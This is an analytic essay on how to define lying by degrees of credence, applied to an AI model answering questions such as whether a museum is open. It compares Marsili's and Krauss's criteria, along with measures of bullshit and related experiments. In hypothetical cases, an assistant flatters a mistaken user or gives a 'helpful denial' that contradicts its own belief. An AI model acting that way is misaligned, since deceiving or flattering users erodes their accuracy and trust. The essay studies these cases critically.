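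The threshold t must be above 0.5, because otherwise a speaker who gives the museum a 0.5 chance of being open would believe both that it is open and that it is closed. The thesis gives no reason to prefer one value above 0.5 to another, and in some versions t varies with the claim and the context. Very high values also face a problem with lottery tickets, since many people hesitate to say flatly that a ticket has lost even when the odds against it are enormous.

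Foley writes that the missing number merely illustrates "the vagueness of belief talk" (quoted in Shaffer 2018). Shaffer accepts that the missing number is no direct objection to the Lockean thesis, but thinks it is a substantive objection to a related one. Foley's answer seems reasonable for a theory of belief, since ordinary words often have vague boundaries. But it doesn't help someone writing a definition for a test, because the test has to give a verdict on an answer at 0.8, and that verdict depends on whether t is 0.75 or 0.95.

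### The cut-off at one half

The comparative condition avoids this problem because it doesn't mention belief, only whether the speaker considers the claim more likely to be false than true. This is its main advantage for anyone applying it to a machine.

Marsili is still wary of treating 0.5 as an exact boundary. The doubts begin with claims that are partly true. If Mickey says that Donald isn't bald, while thinking that Donald is nearly bald, Mickey may be certain about every hair on Donald's head and still take the claim to be only 0.3 true. If such claims count as lies when their degree of truth is 0.5 or less, it is hard to explain why a claim that is 0.51 true should not, or one that is 0.52 true, and so on up to 1. Marsili adds that nobody experiences a difference between 0.49 and 0.51, and that lying is a conscious choice, so a line the speaker can't perceive can't be what makes a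 claim a lie.

Any rule about credence is also limited because a statement can be partly true. An assistant may know that the museum has opened two of its five galleries. It is then certain of all the facts, but "Yes, it is open" is still only roughly right. Being certain that two-fifths of the museum is open differs from having a credence of 0.4 that the museum is open, and an evaluator who records both as "0.4" will confuse imprecision with uncertainty.

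The worry about imperceptible differences also applies to credence. In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili says the comparative condition covers any credence "perceivably lower than 0.5". He treats asserting a claim with a credence of 0.51 as a borderline case, although the philosopher Sam Fox Krauss had argued that such a speaker can be as blameworthy as a liar. If forced to choose, Marsili would say the assertion isn't a lie, because the speaker still leans towards thinking the claim is true.

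It is unclear what "perceivably" means for a language model. Software can easily register the difference between 0.49 and 0.51, but that doesn't show that the model can take the difference into account when it answers. An evaluator can withhold a verdict within a margin of error around the cut-off, which has a similar practical effect. But the reason for that margin is the limited precision of the evaluator's measurements, whereas Marsili's qualification concerns what the speaker can notice.

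The condition also compares two credences, which matters when they don't sum to 1. Marsili offers a version in terms of degrees of confidence so that it doesn't assume speakers think in probabilities. If an assistant gives 0.4 to both "open" and "closed", either answer is dishonest under a plain cut-off of 0.5, but neither is under the comparative condition, because the assistant doesn't lean either way. If it gives 0.55 to "open" and 0.7 to "closed", answering "open" is dishonest under the comparison but not under the plain cut-off. The comparison seems the better test for a system with incoherent credences, because it detects the fault in Niels's answer, which is that he leaned the other way.

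Marsili holds that insincerity comes in degrees: all lies break a norm of sincerity, but presenting a claim as true when one is certain it is false breaks the norm more severely than when one thinks it only slightly more likely to be false than true. An evaluation could reflect this by recording the AI system's credence in its answer as well as the verdict, so that an answer with a credence of 0.1 counts as worse than one with a credence of 0.4.

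### Bullshit

Carson's weaker condition also covers speakers who haven't considered whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit and defined it by indifference to the truth. In one of Marsili's examples, a politician called Nick doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for. When a journalist asks about LGBT rights, Nick says they are central to the party. He has no idea whether this is true and only wants to seem informed. He doesn't believe it, so by Carson's weaker condition he lies. Marsili thinks he clearly doesn't. The comparative condition gives the same result as Marsili's judgment, because Nick isn't more confident that the claim is false than that it is true.

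Philosophers disagree about whether to classify bullshit as misleading. Marsili's survey lists Jennifer Saul, Jörg Meibauer and Andreas Stokke among those who prefer to, with Carson and Gabriel Falkenberg on the other side. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, treats bullshit as a separate category, worse than misleading someone with a truth but less bad than lying. The ranking is based on how each affects the speaker's credibility. We can still trust a misleading speaker to assert only what they believe, and a bullshitter not to assert what they believe to be false, but we can't trust a liar at all.

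An assistant that makes such an assertion might have weighed a museum's website against an old guidebook and ended up at 0.5, or it might have no settled view and say "Yes, it is open" because helpful answers usually go that way. Marsili's 2014 paper considers separating the two by adding to Carson's weaker condition a requirement that the speaker has assessed the claim. This is difficult to check in a language model, because the usual methods of measuring credence return a number whether or not the model has assessed anything. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) leaves such cases out by not counting a model as having lied when the beliefs it expresses are inconsistent. The logic in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* can't represent them, since every speaker in it believes either the claim or its negation.

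*Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a way to measure indifference directly, by looking at how a model's claims vary with its credence over many questions. Its Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average credence in the statements it calls true, μ₀ is its average credence in those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of all its credences, and q is the share of statements it calls true. Since r is a correlation, the index is 0 when the claims follow the credences perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated.

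Suppose three assistants answer questions about the same four museums, and each has a credence of 0.9 that museums A and B are open and 0.1 that C and D are.

| Assistant | A (0.9) | B (0.9) | C (0.1) | D (0.1) | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | open | open | closed | closed | 1 | 0 |
| Liar | closed | closed | open | open | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | open | closed | open | closed | 0 | 1 |

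The liar scores 0, the same as the honest assistant, because the formula ignores the sign of r. This fits Frankfurt's view that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, but it also means that a low index is no evidence of honesty. The index is also undefined for an assistant that says "open" about every museum. Such an assistant is clearly indifferent to the truth, but it calls nothing false, so μ₀ has no value.

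Under the comparative condition, the indifferent assistant's answers B and C count as lies, but A and D do not. The assistant took no more care over A and D, which just happened to match its credences. So bullshit seems to be a separate fault from lying, and it may not show in any single answer. A test that applies a cut-off to each answer needs a second measure, taken over many answers, to detect bullshit.

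### The best guess that is probably wrong

Marsili's examples all concern claims with two possible verdicts, such as whether the cat is dead, but many questions that people ask an assistant have more than two possible answers. Suppose a user asks when the museum closes, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.4 to five o'clock, 0.3 to six, 0.2 to seven and 0.1 to earlier times. "It closes at five" is its best answer, but saying so counts as a lie under Marsili's condition, because the assistant has a credence of 0.6 that the museum doesn't close at five. "It doesn't close at five" would not count as a lie, although it tells the user much less.

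Niels's answer looked like a lie because he thought the opposite was more likely. The assistant here gave the closing time it thought most likely, and its remaining credence is spread over several other times. If it had said six o'clock, at 0.3, it would have passed over an answer it thought more likely. Yet under the comparative condition, both answers get the same verdict and differ only in degree.

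A defender could accept the result and argue that "It closes at five" presents a guess as a fact, and that the assistant should have said five was the most likely time, which it does believe. That is a good rule when someone is about to cross the city to see an exhibition. But it is a better reason to call the answer misleading than to call it a lie, and the comparative condition was meant to distinguish the two.

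Another defence is that the assistant was only guessing. Marsili lists guesses, suppositions and bets among the speech acts that are too weak to be lies. In a pub quiz, or after "What's your best guess?", a flat "five o'clock" is plausibly a guess, and some philosophers think ordinary assertions are often as weak as guesses. The defence works when the setting makes it clear that the user wants a guess, but simply asking when a museum closes doesn't make that clear.

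The condition could also require the assistant to be more confident in its answer than in each rival answer, instead of in the negation. This agrees with Friedl and colleagues, who count the most probable answer as the honest one, and it gives the same verdicts as before on yes-or-no questions. However, the result depends on how one divides up the rivals. The assistant has more credence in five o'clock than in any other hour, but less than in "after five", which has a credence of 0.5. And if the user asks how many people visited last year, the most likely exact figure might count as sincere with a credence of only 0.01. Requiring a minimum credence would prevent that, but the minimum would be another number to justify.

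On balance, comparing the answer with its rivals is a better way to judge whether the assistant lied than using a fixed cut-off, provided the evaluator lists the rivals before looking at the answer. The comparison doesn't show whether the assistant should have admitted how unsure it was.

### A hundred claims at 0.98

Long answers raise the reverse difficulty. Suppose the user asks for a list of museums that open on Mondays, and the assistant names 100, with a credence of 0.98 in each. Every entry passes all four conditions, even with the threshold for belief at 0.95. If the entries are independent, the assistant's credence that the whole list is correct should be

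0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The assistant should expect about two mistakes in the list. The first 35 entries more likely than not contain at least one. To have a credence above 0.5 that the whole list is correct, the assistant would need a credence of at least 0.993 in each entry.

This is a version of the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a book but also reasonably believes that the book contains an error. Hawthorne and Bovens use it, along with lotteries, to work out how belief relates to degrees of confidence. For any threshold below 1, each claim in a long enough list of independent claims can pass while their conjunction fails.

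One reply is that the assistant asserted 100 separate claims, but not their conjunction. Each assertion was sincere, and the two that turn out wrong are honest mistakes. This is mostly right. When a good reference book contains misprints, we don't call its author a liar. But the reply fails if the assistant adds, "I've checked, and everything on this list is correct." That sentence asserts the conjunction, in which the assistant has a credence of 0.13, so it is a lie under every condition in the table except the one that requires outright disbelief.

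The reply also makes the verdict depend on whether claims are written as one sentence or two. If a system has a credence of 0.7 in each of two independent claims, that the museum is open and that its café is open, both pass the comparative condition as separate sentences. Joined by "and", they form one claim with a credence of 0.49, which fails, even though a user would learn the same thing from either version. An evaluator can remove this effect by splitting every answer into its smallest claims before judging it, but then the joined sentence passes and the evaluator no longer judges the answer as a whole.

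Raising the cut-off with the length of the answer seems worse, because the same sentence about a museum would be honest in a list of ten and dishonest in a list of 100, even though the assistant is equally sure of it in both.

The figure of 0.13 is also correct only if errors in the entries are independent. If the assistant took all 100 entries from a single directory, they may be right or wrong together, and its credence in the whole list could be as high as 0.98. If the errors overlapped as little as possible, that credence could be 0. An evaluator who knows only the assistant's credence in each claim can't tell where in that range its credence in the whole list falls.

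The most natural remedy is for the assistant to say that a couple of the entries are probably out of date. It has good reason to believe this, and the user can then check any museum that matters. Careful authors routinely give such warnings, although a strict logician might object that the assistant contradicts itself by asserting 100 claims and also that they aren't all true. No cut-off on single claims requires the warning, so a definition meant to require it must do so separately, as part of the wider duty not to mislead.

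### What people call a lie, and when they tell one

The arguments so far rest on philosophers' intuitions about cases, and Marsili admits that these tend to be weak in the middle of the scale. Experiments on ordinary usage could in principle help. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, describe a 1981 study in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to rate statements from 1 (very sure it's not a lie) to 7 (very sure it is). A false statement that the speaker believed to be false and made in order to deceive averaged 6.96. The average was 4.70 without the intention to deceive, and 3.48 when the speaker didn't believe the statement to be false.

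So disbelief strongly affects ordinary judgements, apparently more than the intention to deceive does. But these stories differed only in whether the speaker disbelieved the statement, not in how strongly. Arico and Fallis's own experiments concern other matters, such as lies that everyone can see through and statements with a disclaimer.

No known study measures how judgements of lying change across the full range of credences. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment in which different groups read the same story, with only the speaker's confidence varied, and say whether the speaker lied. Until someone runs it, nobody knows whether ordinary judgements change sharply at 0.5, change gradually, or change at different points for different kinds of claim. Anyone who adopts 0.5 as the cut-off can therefore argue for it, but can't claim that it reflects established usage.

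The evidence is better on when people choose to be insincere. In *People are more likely to be insincere when they are more likely…*, Leblois and Bonnefon begin with a lemonade seller who believes the lemons aren't organic. A customer asks if they are. Leblois and Bonnefon ask whether saying yes is still a lie if the seller is only 90% sure they aren't, or only 51% sure. They don't answer this, but they predict that people will find it easier to say yes as they become less confident that the answer is no, because they can tell themselves it isn't really a lie.

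They tested the idea on 57 people recruited at a campus library, who competed in a quiz for a prize of 50 euros. In the first phase, participants saw 20 questions, each with four options whose text was hidden. They saw only the share of earlier players who had picked each option. On some questions the earlier players had nearly agreed (0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02), and on others they had split almost evenly (0.27, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.22). Participants chose an option for themselves and then recommended one to a competitor, who would supposedly see neither the text nor the shares. A recommendation counted as insincere if it differed from the participant's own choice. The recommendations never went to anyone, but participants received made-up ones in a second phase to keep the story believable.

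Participants picked the most popular option 71% of the time. Overall, 34% of their recommendations were insincere, ranging from 18% to 51% across questions. The less support a participant's own choice had, the more often they recommended something else. Across the 20 questions, the correlation between the two was −0.79, with a confidence interval from −0.91 to −0.53.

A purely selfish player would probably have shown the opposite pattern. If the shares are a fair guide to which option is right, steering a competitor from the favourite to the runner-up hurts them a lot when the shares are 0.90 and 0.05, and hardly at all when they are 0.27 and 0.25. Yet participants did this more often when they gained less from it. That fits the prediction that people avoid obvious lies to keep a good opinion of themselves. It also fits the explanation that participants who saw little difference between the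 options didn't much care which one they wrote down. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody asked participants which recommendations they regarded as lies.

The scoring is another case with many possible answers. On the most evenly split question, participants who recommended their own choice counted as sincere even if its support was only 0.27. Under the comparative condition, that recommendation would be a lie if the participant's credence matched the support, and so would every other recommendation they could have made. Leblois and Bonnefon needed a standard that someone could meet on every question, so they compared each answer with the participant's own best guess.

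They apply their result to the wording of honesty pledges. Someone who promises that "the information I am providing is true" can excuse a claim they don't believe by reflecting that it might be true. They suggest a promise to give one's "best assessment of the truth" instead. Neither wording settles every museum case. The suggested pledge rules out "Yes, it is open" at a credence of 0.4, because the better assessment is that the museum is closed, but it permits "It closes at five" at the same credence.

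## Judging a claim by its expected effect on the listener's accuracy

If the museum assistant has a credence of 0.55 and says "Yes, it is open", it passes the comparative insincerity condition, because it thinks the claim is more likely true than false. But the user can't see that credence, and someone who had no idea whether the museum was open may well end up 90% sure that it is. Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, argues that we blame liars for misleading people in this way, and that a definition of lying should start from that fact.

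### The risk a liar imposes

Krauss starts from the idea that people act on their credences and tend not to get what they want when those credences are inaccurate. Someone who trusts a liar usually ends up with a less accurate credence in the claim, a loss Krauss calls epistemic damage. Expected epistemic damage is the loss the speaker expects, calculated from the speaker's own credence. For example, an assistant might tell a user that a museum is open while thinking it is closed. If the museum is in fact open, the user suffers no epistemic damage, but the assistant expected some.

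The expected damage to the listener's accuracy grows with the speaker's confidence that the claim is false. "It won't rain" sounds the same from someone who is 60% sure of rain as from someone who is 99% sure, so the listener should respond to both in the same way. But the speaker who is 99% sure expects the listener to end up further from the truth. Krauss (2019), in *Three Essays on Applied Epistemology*, concludes that this speaker is more to blame, other things being equal. Other things often aren't equal, and Krauss accepts that a lie about heart medication is worse than a lie about the weather, even if it does less damage to the listener's accuracy.

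Krauss defends measuring epistemic damage, rather than measuring practical harm directly, by comparing it to blood loss. Blood loss presumably matters only because of its effects on health, but medical staff measure it anyway because those effects depend on the patient and may not be known yet. The comparison fits the museum assistant well, since the assistant rarely finds out what a user did with its answer.

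Krauss then poses a dilemma for the standard definition. Suppose a speaker is 0.6 confident that it will rain and says that it won't. If 0.6 is too low for belief, the speaker hasn't lied, yet their fault differs from a liar's only in degree. Krauss compares this to defining theft as taking property worth at least $100, which would leave us wondering why taking $40 isn't theft too. Either the belief requirement is wrong, or lying isn't an especially interesting category. Krauss prefers to give up the requirement.

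Marsili's condition already counts the rain case as a lie, so Krauss uses a different case against it. A speaker with a credence of 0.51 in a claim asserts it to a listener whose credence is 0.5, expecting the listener to move to 0.8. That would take the listener from almost exactly the credence the speaker thinks is reasonable to one far from it.

### From the requirement to a cut-off

Krauss replaces the belief requirement with the worse-off requirement. Under this requirement, a speaker lies about p only if, supposing the audience trusts the speaker about p at all, the speaker expects the audience to suffer more than zero epistemic damage with respect to p.

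The supposition about trust lets Krauss stay neutral on whether lying requires an intention to deceive, because a speaker who expects nobody to believe an obvious lie can still meet the definition. The words "with respect to p" exclude misleading truths. If the assistant truthfully reports a museum's usual Monday hours, knowing that it is closed this Monday, the report damages the user's credence in a different claim, that the museum is open this Monday. Krauss thinks such a speaker can be blameworthy for a closely related reason without having lied.

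Krauss doesn't calculate a cut-off, but a scoring rule supplies one. Suppose the speaker has credence c and expects the listener to move from x₀ up to x₁. On the Brier score, the speaker expects a credence of r to score (r − c)² plus an amount that is the same for every r, so

expected damage = (x₁ − c)² − (x₀ − c)² = (x₁ − x₀)(x₁ + x₀ − 2c)

The expected damage is positive when c is below a cut-off of (x₀ + x₁) ÷ 2, the midpoint between the listener's probabilities before and after hearing the claim. In Krauss's case, the cut-off is 0.65 and the expected damage is 0.29² − 0.01² = 0.084.

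For a museum user who moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the cut-off is 0.7:

| Assistant's credence | Expected damage | Worse-off requirement | Comparative condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | met | met |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | met | met |
| 0.55 | 0.12 | met | not met |
| 0.8 | −0.08 | not met | not met |
| 0.97 | −0.22 | not met | not met |

A negative figure means the assistant expects the user to become more accurate. For a listener who starts at 0.5, the cut-off ranges from just above 0.5, if the listener's probability hardly changes, to 0.75, if the listener becomes certain. So for an undecided listener who barely trusts the speaker, the requirement gives roughly Marsili's cut-off.

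The requirement also gives sensible results for a best guess that is probably wrong. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.4 that the museum closes at five, higher than its credence in any other time, and the user's credence starts at 0.25. If the user takes "It closes at five" as a fact and moves to 0.85, the expected damage is 0.45² − 0.15² = 0.18. If the user asked for a guess and moves only to 0.4, the answer improves the user's expected accuracy. The comparative condition gives the same result in both cases, unless a guess doesn't count as an assertion.

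The choice of scoring rule affects the cut-off. The logarithmic score penalises a credence by −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to what actually happened. Its cut-off is about 0.66 in Krauss's case and 0.73 in the museum case, so the choice makes little difference here, but it matters more if the user becomes completely certain. The Brier cut-off is then 0.75, while the logarithmic cut-off is 1 because the logarithmic penalty for certainty in a falsehood is infinite.

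The disagreement with Marsili disappears under a third measure, which treats inaccuracy as plain distance from the truth, so that a credence of 0.8 in a true claim is wrong by 0.2. The expected damage is then (x₁ − x₀)(1 − 2c), and the cut-off is always 0.5 for a listener who moves upwards. Krauss says that the argument needs only the widely accepted assumption that a credence becomes more accurate as it approaches the truth, which plain distance satisfies. But Krauss also assumes that speakers should expect their own credence to be more accurate than any other. Plain distance violates this, because a speaker at 0.51 should expect to do better by becoming certain. The objection to Marsili therefore depends on using a proper scoring rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two attempts to characterise inaccuracy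 that support using one, since both single out the Brier score.

Another limitation of the midpoint formula is that it assumes the listener will respond the same way whether or not the claim is true. The forum post *a criteron for deception* gives a case where that assumption fails. The post defines deception as expected misinformation, using what amounts to the logarithmic score. A patient with odd heart symptoms describes them honestly to a cardiologist, expecting the cardiologist to become confident of some diagnosis that the patient doesn't currently think likely. The patient expects the cardiologist's view to move away from the patient's own and to become more accurate.

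Suppose a patient and a cardiologist both give a certain condition a probability of 0.3, and the patient expects the cardiologist to move to 0.95 if the condition is present and 0.05 if it isn't. The cardiologist moves away from 0.3 either way, but the patient expects the cardiologist's Brier score to improve from 0.21 to 0.0025. So Krauss is wrong to say that speakers should expect anyone who moves further from their credence to become less accurate. The worse-off requirement still holds, because it concerns expected accuracy. But when users know more than the assistant, an evaluator has to calculate the expected scores instead of relying on the midpoint.

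### When the listener knows the speaker's rule

How much a listener should change their belief on hearing a bare assertion depends on how sure speakers usually are when they assert things, which depends in turn on the confidence cut-off they use. The following illustration, the author's own and not Krauss's, shows how the listener's change in belief and the speakers' cut-off can settle at stable values.

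Suppose a speaker's credences are well calibrated and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker asserts p at a credence of t or above, asserts not-p at 1 − t or below, and otherwise stays silent. The listener starts at 0.5 and knows this rule. On hearing p, the listener should move to the average credence of speakers who would assert it, (1 + t) ÷ 2. The midpoint between 0.5 and that figure is

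(2 + t) ÷ 4

If speakers use a cut-off of 0.5, listeners move to 0.75, and the worse-off requirement raises the cut-off to 0.625. If speakers adopt 0.625, listeners have reason to trust them a little more, which raises the cut-off to 0.656. Repeating this brings the cut-off, t, to 2/3, where t = (2 + t) ÷ 4 and listeners move to 5/6.

In this model, the same cut-off of 2/3 also gives listeners the largest average gain in Brier accuracy. The average gain for a cut-off of t is t²(1 − t) ÷ 2, which is 0.063 at 0.5, 0.074 at 2/3 and 0.023 at 0.95. At 0.95 the speaker is very reliable but stays silent nine times out of ten. The best cut-off depends on the Brier score, the spread of credences and the lack of any way to hedge, so 2/3 isn't a general answer. If speakers were nearly certain whenever they spoke, the best cut-off would be close to 0.75.

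The worse-off requirement can also count against an assistant for following a policy that helps the user and that the user asked for. Suppose the user in the model insists on a one-word answer, so the assistant has to say yes or no at every credence. The user knows this and moves only to 0.75 after a "yes". On average the user gains 0.063 from asking, which is better than silence. But when the assistant's credence is 0.55, its "yes" has an expected damage of 0.038 and so meets the requirement.

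Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, identifies a similar problem for theories that define deception by the effects of signals rather than by intent. Under those theories, a sender and receiver can count as manipulative and deceptive even when they cooperate perfectly. One could judge policies instead of single answers, but a deliberate lie could then go unnoticed among many helpful truths.

Another forum post, *maybe lying can't exist*, asks whether a predator that copies its prey's mating flashes still deceives prey that have come to expect this. The flash is no longer evidence for "mate" over "predator", so it doesn't move the prey's beliefs in the wrong direction. Similarly, a user who has learned that an assistant says "yes" about every museum will ignore the answer, so it won't make their beliefs less accurate. Under Krauss's proviso, this doesn't excuse the assistant, because the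 requirement concerns what would happen if the user trusted it.

### Benton's cases and the helpful denial

Benton (2018) offers three counterexamples in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*. In Cases 2 and 3, the speaker expects the listener to become at least slightly more confident in what the speaker asserts.

| Case | Speaker's credence in p | Listener's credence in p | Speaker asserts | Expected damage |
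|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | not-p | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | not-p | some |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | p | some |

In Case 1, the assistant is certain that the museum is open, but tells a user who is certain that it is closed, "Yes, it's closed." The answer looks like a plain lie, but it doesn't meet the requirement because the user's credence that the museum is open can't fall any lower. In Case 2, the user slightly doubts that it is closed, so the same answer meets the requirement. Benton thinks that if either answer is a lie, both are.

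In Case 3 the assistant is trying to tell the truth, but it expects the user to end up above 0.8 and so be worse off. Benton adds that if the speakers in Cases 2 and 3 expect to do equal damage, Krauss has to blame them equally. The expected damage can be equal. On the Brier score, it is 0.018 both when the user in Case 2 falls from 0.10 to 0.09 and when the user in Case 3 rises from 0.80 to 0.935.

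Krauss replies that Case 1 only looks like a lie to someone who already accepts the belief requirement. The speaker in that case also can't intend to deceive, because they know that nothing will change the listener's mind. In reply to Cases 1 and 2, Krauss argues that two speakers can be equally sure that what they say is false, yet only one of them may be lying. Someone in a white sweater who says "I am wearing a blue sweater" can deceive a blind audience but not a sighted one, so anyone who thinks lying requires an intention to deceive will call it a lie only when the audience is blind. On Case 3, Krauss says that the listener might not change their credence at all, and that such cases are rare and involve little blame. Anyone still troubled can add a condition excluding speakers who have high credence in what they assert.

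The reply to Case 1 isn't convincing. Marsili points out that, on most standard accounts, giving someone another reason to keep a false belief is a way of deceiving them. An assistant does this when it agrees with a mistaken user to please them, and it would be odd to clear the assistant of deception because the user was already completely convinced.

The reply to Case 3 partly changes the example, since Benton stipulates that the speaker expects the listener's credence to change. Such cases would not be rare for an assistant either, because people often ask it to confirm things they already think are likely. If a user moves from 0.8 to 0.95 on hearing "yes", the cut-off is 0.875, and an assistant that is 85% sure falls below it. The expected loss of accuracy is less than 0.01, so Krauss is right that there is little to blame. But the extra condition Krauss offers would need its own minimum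 credence, which the requirement was supposed to make unnecessary.

An anonymous referee put another case to Krauss. Speaker A has a credence of 0.6 in p and knows that listener B is at 0.9. A also knows that B's evidence will keep B from falling much below 0.6. To bring B closer to A's own credence, A says that p is false. If B drops to 0.6, the expected damage is 0² − 0.3² = −0.09, so B is better off and A hasn't lied by Krauss's test. A has lied under the comparative condition, because A's credence in the denial is only 0.4. Krauss argues that A doesn't intend to deceive B. If the case still seems like a lie, Krauss accepts that result because the requirement gets many other cases right.

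The worse-off requirement is a bigger problem for an assistant. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a museum is open, and the assistant also thinks it is probably open. The requirement would allow the assistant to say "No, it's closed" as long as it expected the user's credence to stay above 0.3. It would also allow the assistant to say "Yes, it is open" at a credence of 0.4, if it expected the user to move from 0.1 to 0.6. In both cases the assistant could have told the user how sure it was instead. Users who learned that it sometimes says the opposite of what it thinks, for their own good, would have reason to discount everything else it told them. This is a good reason not to use the requirement as the only test of what an assistant may assert.

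### Lies that only create doubt

The requirement does better with lies that aren't meant to be believed. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls an assertion that p a knowledge-lie if the speaker means to stop the listener from knowing that p is untrue, but doesn't mean to make the listener believe p. Suppose a user has read that the museum is closed and puts the probability that it is open at only 0.05. The assistant puts it at 0.01 but says that the museum is open, expecting the user to move to 0.4. The user still doesn't think the museum is open, but is no longer sure enough that it is closed to make other plans.

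Sorensen held that knowledge-lies don't deceive. Krauss sides with Julia Staffel and Don Fallis, who reply that the interesting ones do deceive, because they make the listener more confident in a falsehood. They also count as deceptive under the worse-off requirement. In the museum example, the expected damage is 0.39² − 0.04² = 0.15, though the listener forms no false belief.

*Knowledge‐lies re‐examined* (2017) proposes a different account, in which the liar aims to make the listener stop trusting any testimony about p. A user who hears the assistant contradict a website might then disregard both and return to a credence of 0.5, which would harm the user's accuracy even more than moving to 0.4. But Krauss's requirement assumes that the user trusts the assistant about the museum, and this user no longer trusts any testimony about it. This kind of knowledge-lie may therefore fall outside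 the requirement, and Krauss concedes that perhaps not all knowledge-lies count as lies.

### Two aims of a definition

A disagreement about what a definition of lying is for underlies these disputes. Marsili distinguishes descriptive accuracy (matching the ordinary use of "lie") from moral import (identifying what is wrong with lying). Krauss prioritizes moral import, whereas most philosophers in this debate try to define lying first and then explain separately why it is wrong.

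Marsili argues that Krauss can't have moral import without descriptive accuracy. These three claims can't all be true:

- All lies are blameworthy in the same way.
- Lies are blameworthy only if they meet the worse-off requirement.
- Some lies don't meet the worse-off requirement.

Marsili takes Benton's Case 1 to establish the third claim. Anyone who wants a definition of lying to explain why lying is blameworthy must also keep the first claim, and so has to reject the second. The argument is valid, but Krauss can still deny that Case 1 is a case of lying. One could also doubt that all lies share a single fault.

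Marsili holds that lying is wrong because it breaches a sincerity norm, whereas Krauss holds that it is wrong because of its expected consequences. Lying can still be justified on Marsili's view, since other considerations can outweigh the norm.

Marsili then offers a partial reconciliation. All lies violate the sincerity norm, and the comparative condition identifies them. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and expected epistemic damage measures how bad they are as attempts to deceive, though Marsili thinks Benton's cases show that the measure needs work. On this view, the museum answer at 0.4 is a lie and usually also an attempt to deceive. The answer at 0.55 isn't a lie, but it can be dishonest in the wider sense, because the assistant expects to leave the user with a worse estimate.

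In a footnote, Marsili considers the more radical project of looking for a morally important concept, "lying*", which might not match ordinary usage but could help with moral theory or lawmaking. Marsili calls this project coherent and possibly worthwhile, but distinct from analysing what people mean by "lying". Someone writing rules for an AI system is in much the same position as a lawmaker, so a mismatch with ordinary usage isn't a decisive objection. The helpful denial is still a problem, because we don't want assistants to behave that way, whatever we call it.

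### What happens when trust changes

Krauss considers one assertion at a time, but a user who catches an assistant making mistakes will trust it less. In *Lying more or less*, Borut Trpin, Anna Dobrosovestnova and Sebastian Götzendorfer studied this with computer simulations, measuring the damage a listener actually suffers over many statements rather than the damage the speaker expects.

In their game, a magician picks one of 11 coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A player has to work out which coin it is. In each round:

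1. The magician predicts heads or tails.
2. The player adjusts the probability of each coin in light of the prediction, giving it more or less weight according to trust.
3. The coin lands, and the player adjusts the probabilities again.
4. The player updates trust to (correct predictions + 1) ÷ (all predictions + 2).

Trust starts at 0.5, where the player ignores the magician. Below that, the player treats a prediction as evidence for the opposite. The researchers varied how often the magician lied and tried three styles of lying. A "simple" liar names the less likely side, a "gambler" secretly flips the coin, predicts the opposite of the result, then flips it again, and a "clairvoyant" knows the coming result and predicts the opposite. They ran 1,000 simulations of 500 rounds for each combination of style, frequency and coin, for a total of 363,000 simulations.

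When the magician lied constantly, the lies did the most damage when the magician was moderately confident they were false, such as predicting tails for a coin with a 0.7 or 0.8 chance of heads. If the coin always landed heads, the player soon learned to believe the opposite of every prediction. If the coin was fair, trust stayed near 0.5 and the player mostly ignored the magician. For coins between these extremes, the predictions were right often enough to be hard to use, and the player did worse than one who ignored them. When the magician lied less often, the damage shrank because trust drifted back towards 0.5.

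The result most relevant to Krauss concerns a magician who always names the *more* likely side. At a probability of 0.7, this harmed the listener's accuracy almost as much as always naming the less likely side. Trpin and colleagues adopt Marsili's cut-off for lies and call this "partial truth-telling", or misleading if the speaker means to deceive, rather than lying. But they conclude that people should flatly assert only what they are highly confident is true, which supports Krauss's worry about assertions just above 0.5.

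This conclusion depends heavily on how the simulated player reasons. A magician who says "tails" every time gives no new information in round 400, but the player still treats it as new evidence. If the coin has a 0.7 chance of heads and trust has settled at 0.3, the model's formulas lead the player to favour the 0.8 coin over the correct one. The same mistake explains why truthful predictions do similar damage, since "heads" at a trust of 0.7 has the same effect as "tails" at 0.3. With the 0.9 coin, the formulas would favour a 0.95 coin, but the game doesn't include one, and the first tails rules out the coin that always lands heads. So the finding that very confident lies do less harm is partly due to the choice of coins. A player who noticed that the magician's predictions never varied would ignore them.

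The player also sees at once whether each prediction was right. Trpin and colleagues acknowledge that people often learn this much later or never. They expect similar results in most such cases, though the listener would ignore the speaker for longer. But they say that a speaker the listener already trusts could do much more damage. An assistant whose users trust it and check few of its answers seems closer to that exception.

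The researchers also tested players who trusted the magician for the first 5 to 50 rounds, then ignored the predictions until measured trust fell below a set level. Moderately confident lies were still the most damaging. More credulous players mostly suffered less damage than suspicious ones, because they took longer to begin over-correcting for the lies.

### What the requirement asks of an assistant

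Krauss lists four inputs that determine expected damage: the speaker's credence, the speaker's estimate of the listener's starting credence, the speaker's estimate of the listener's trust, and the scoring rule. Applying a fixed cut-off requires only the speaker's credence. The table gives the Brier cut-off for four users who ask whether the museum is open, which shows how much the other inputs matter.

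| User | Before | After "Yes, it is open" | Cut-off | Assistant at 0.4 | At 0.55 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided and trusting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | worse off | worse off | better off |
| Undecided and wary | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.53 | worse off | better off | better off |
| Already fairly sure | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.875 | worse off | worse off | worse off |
| Doubtful | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | better off | better off | better off |

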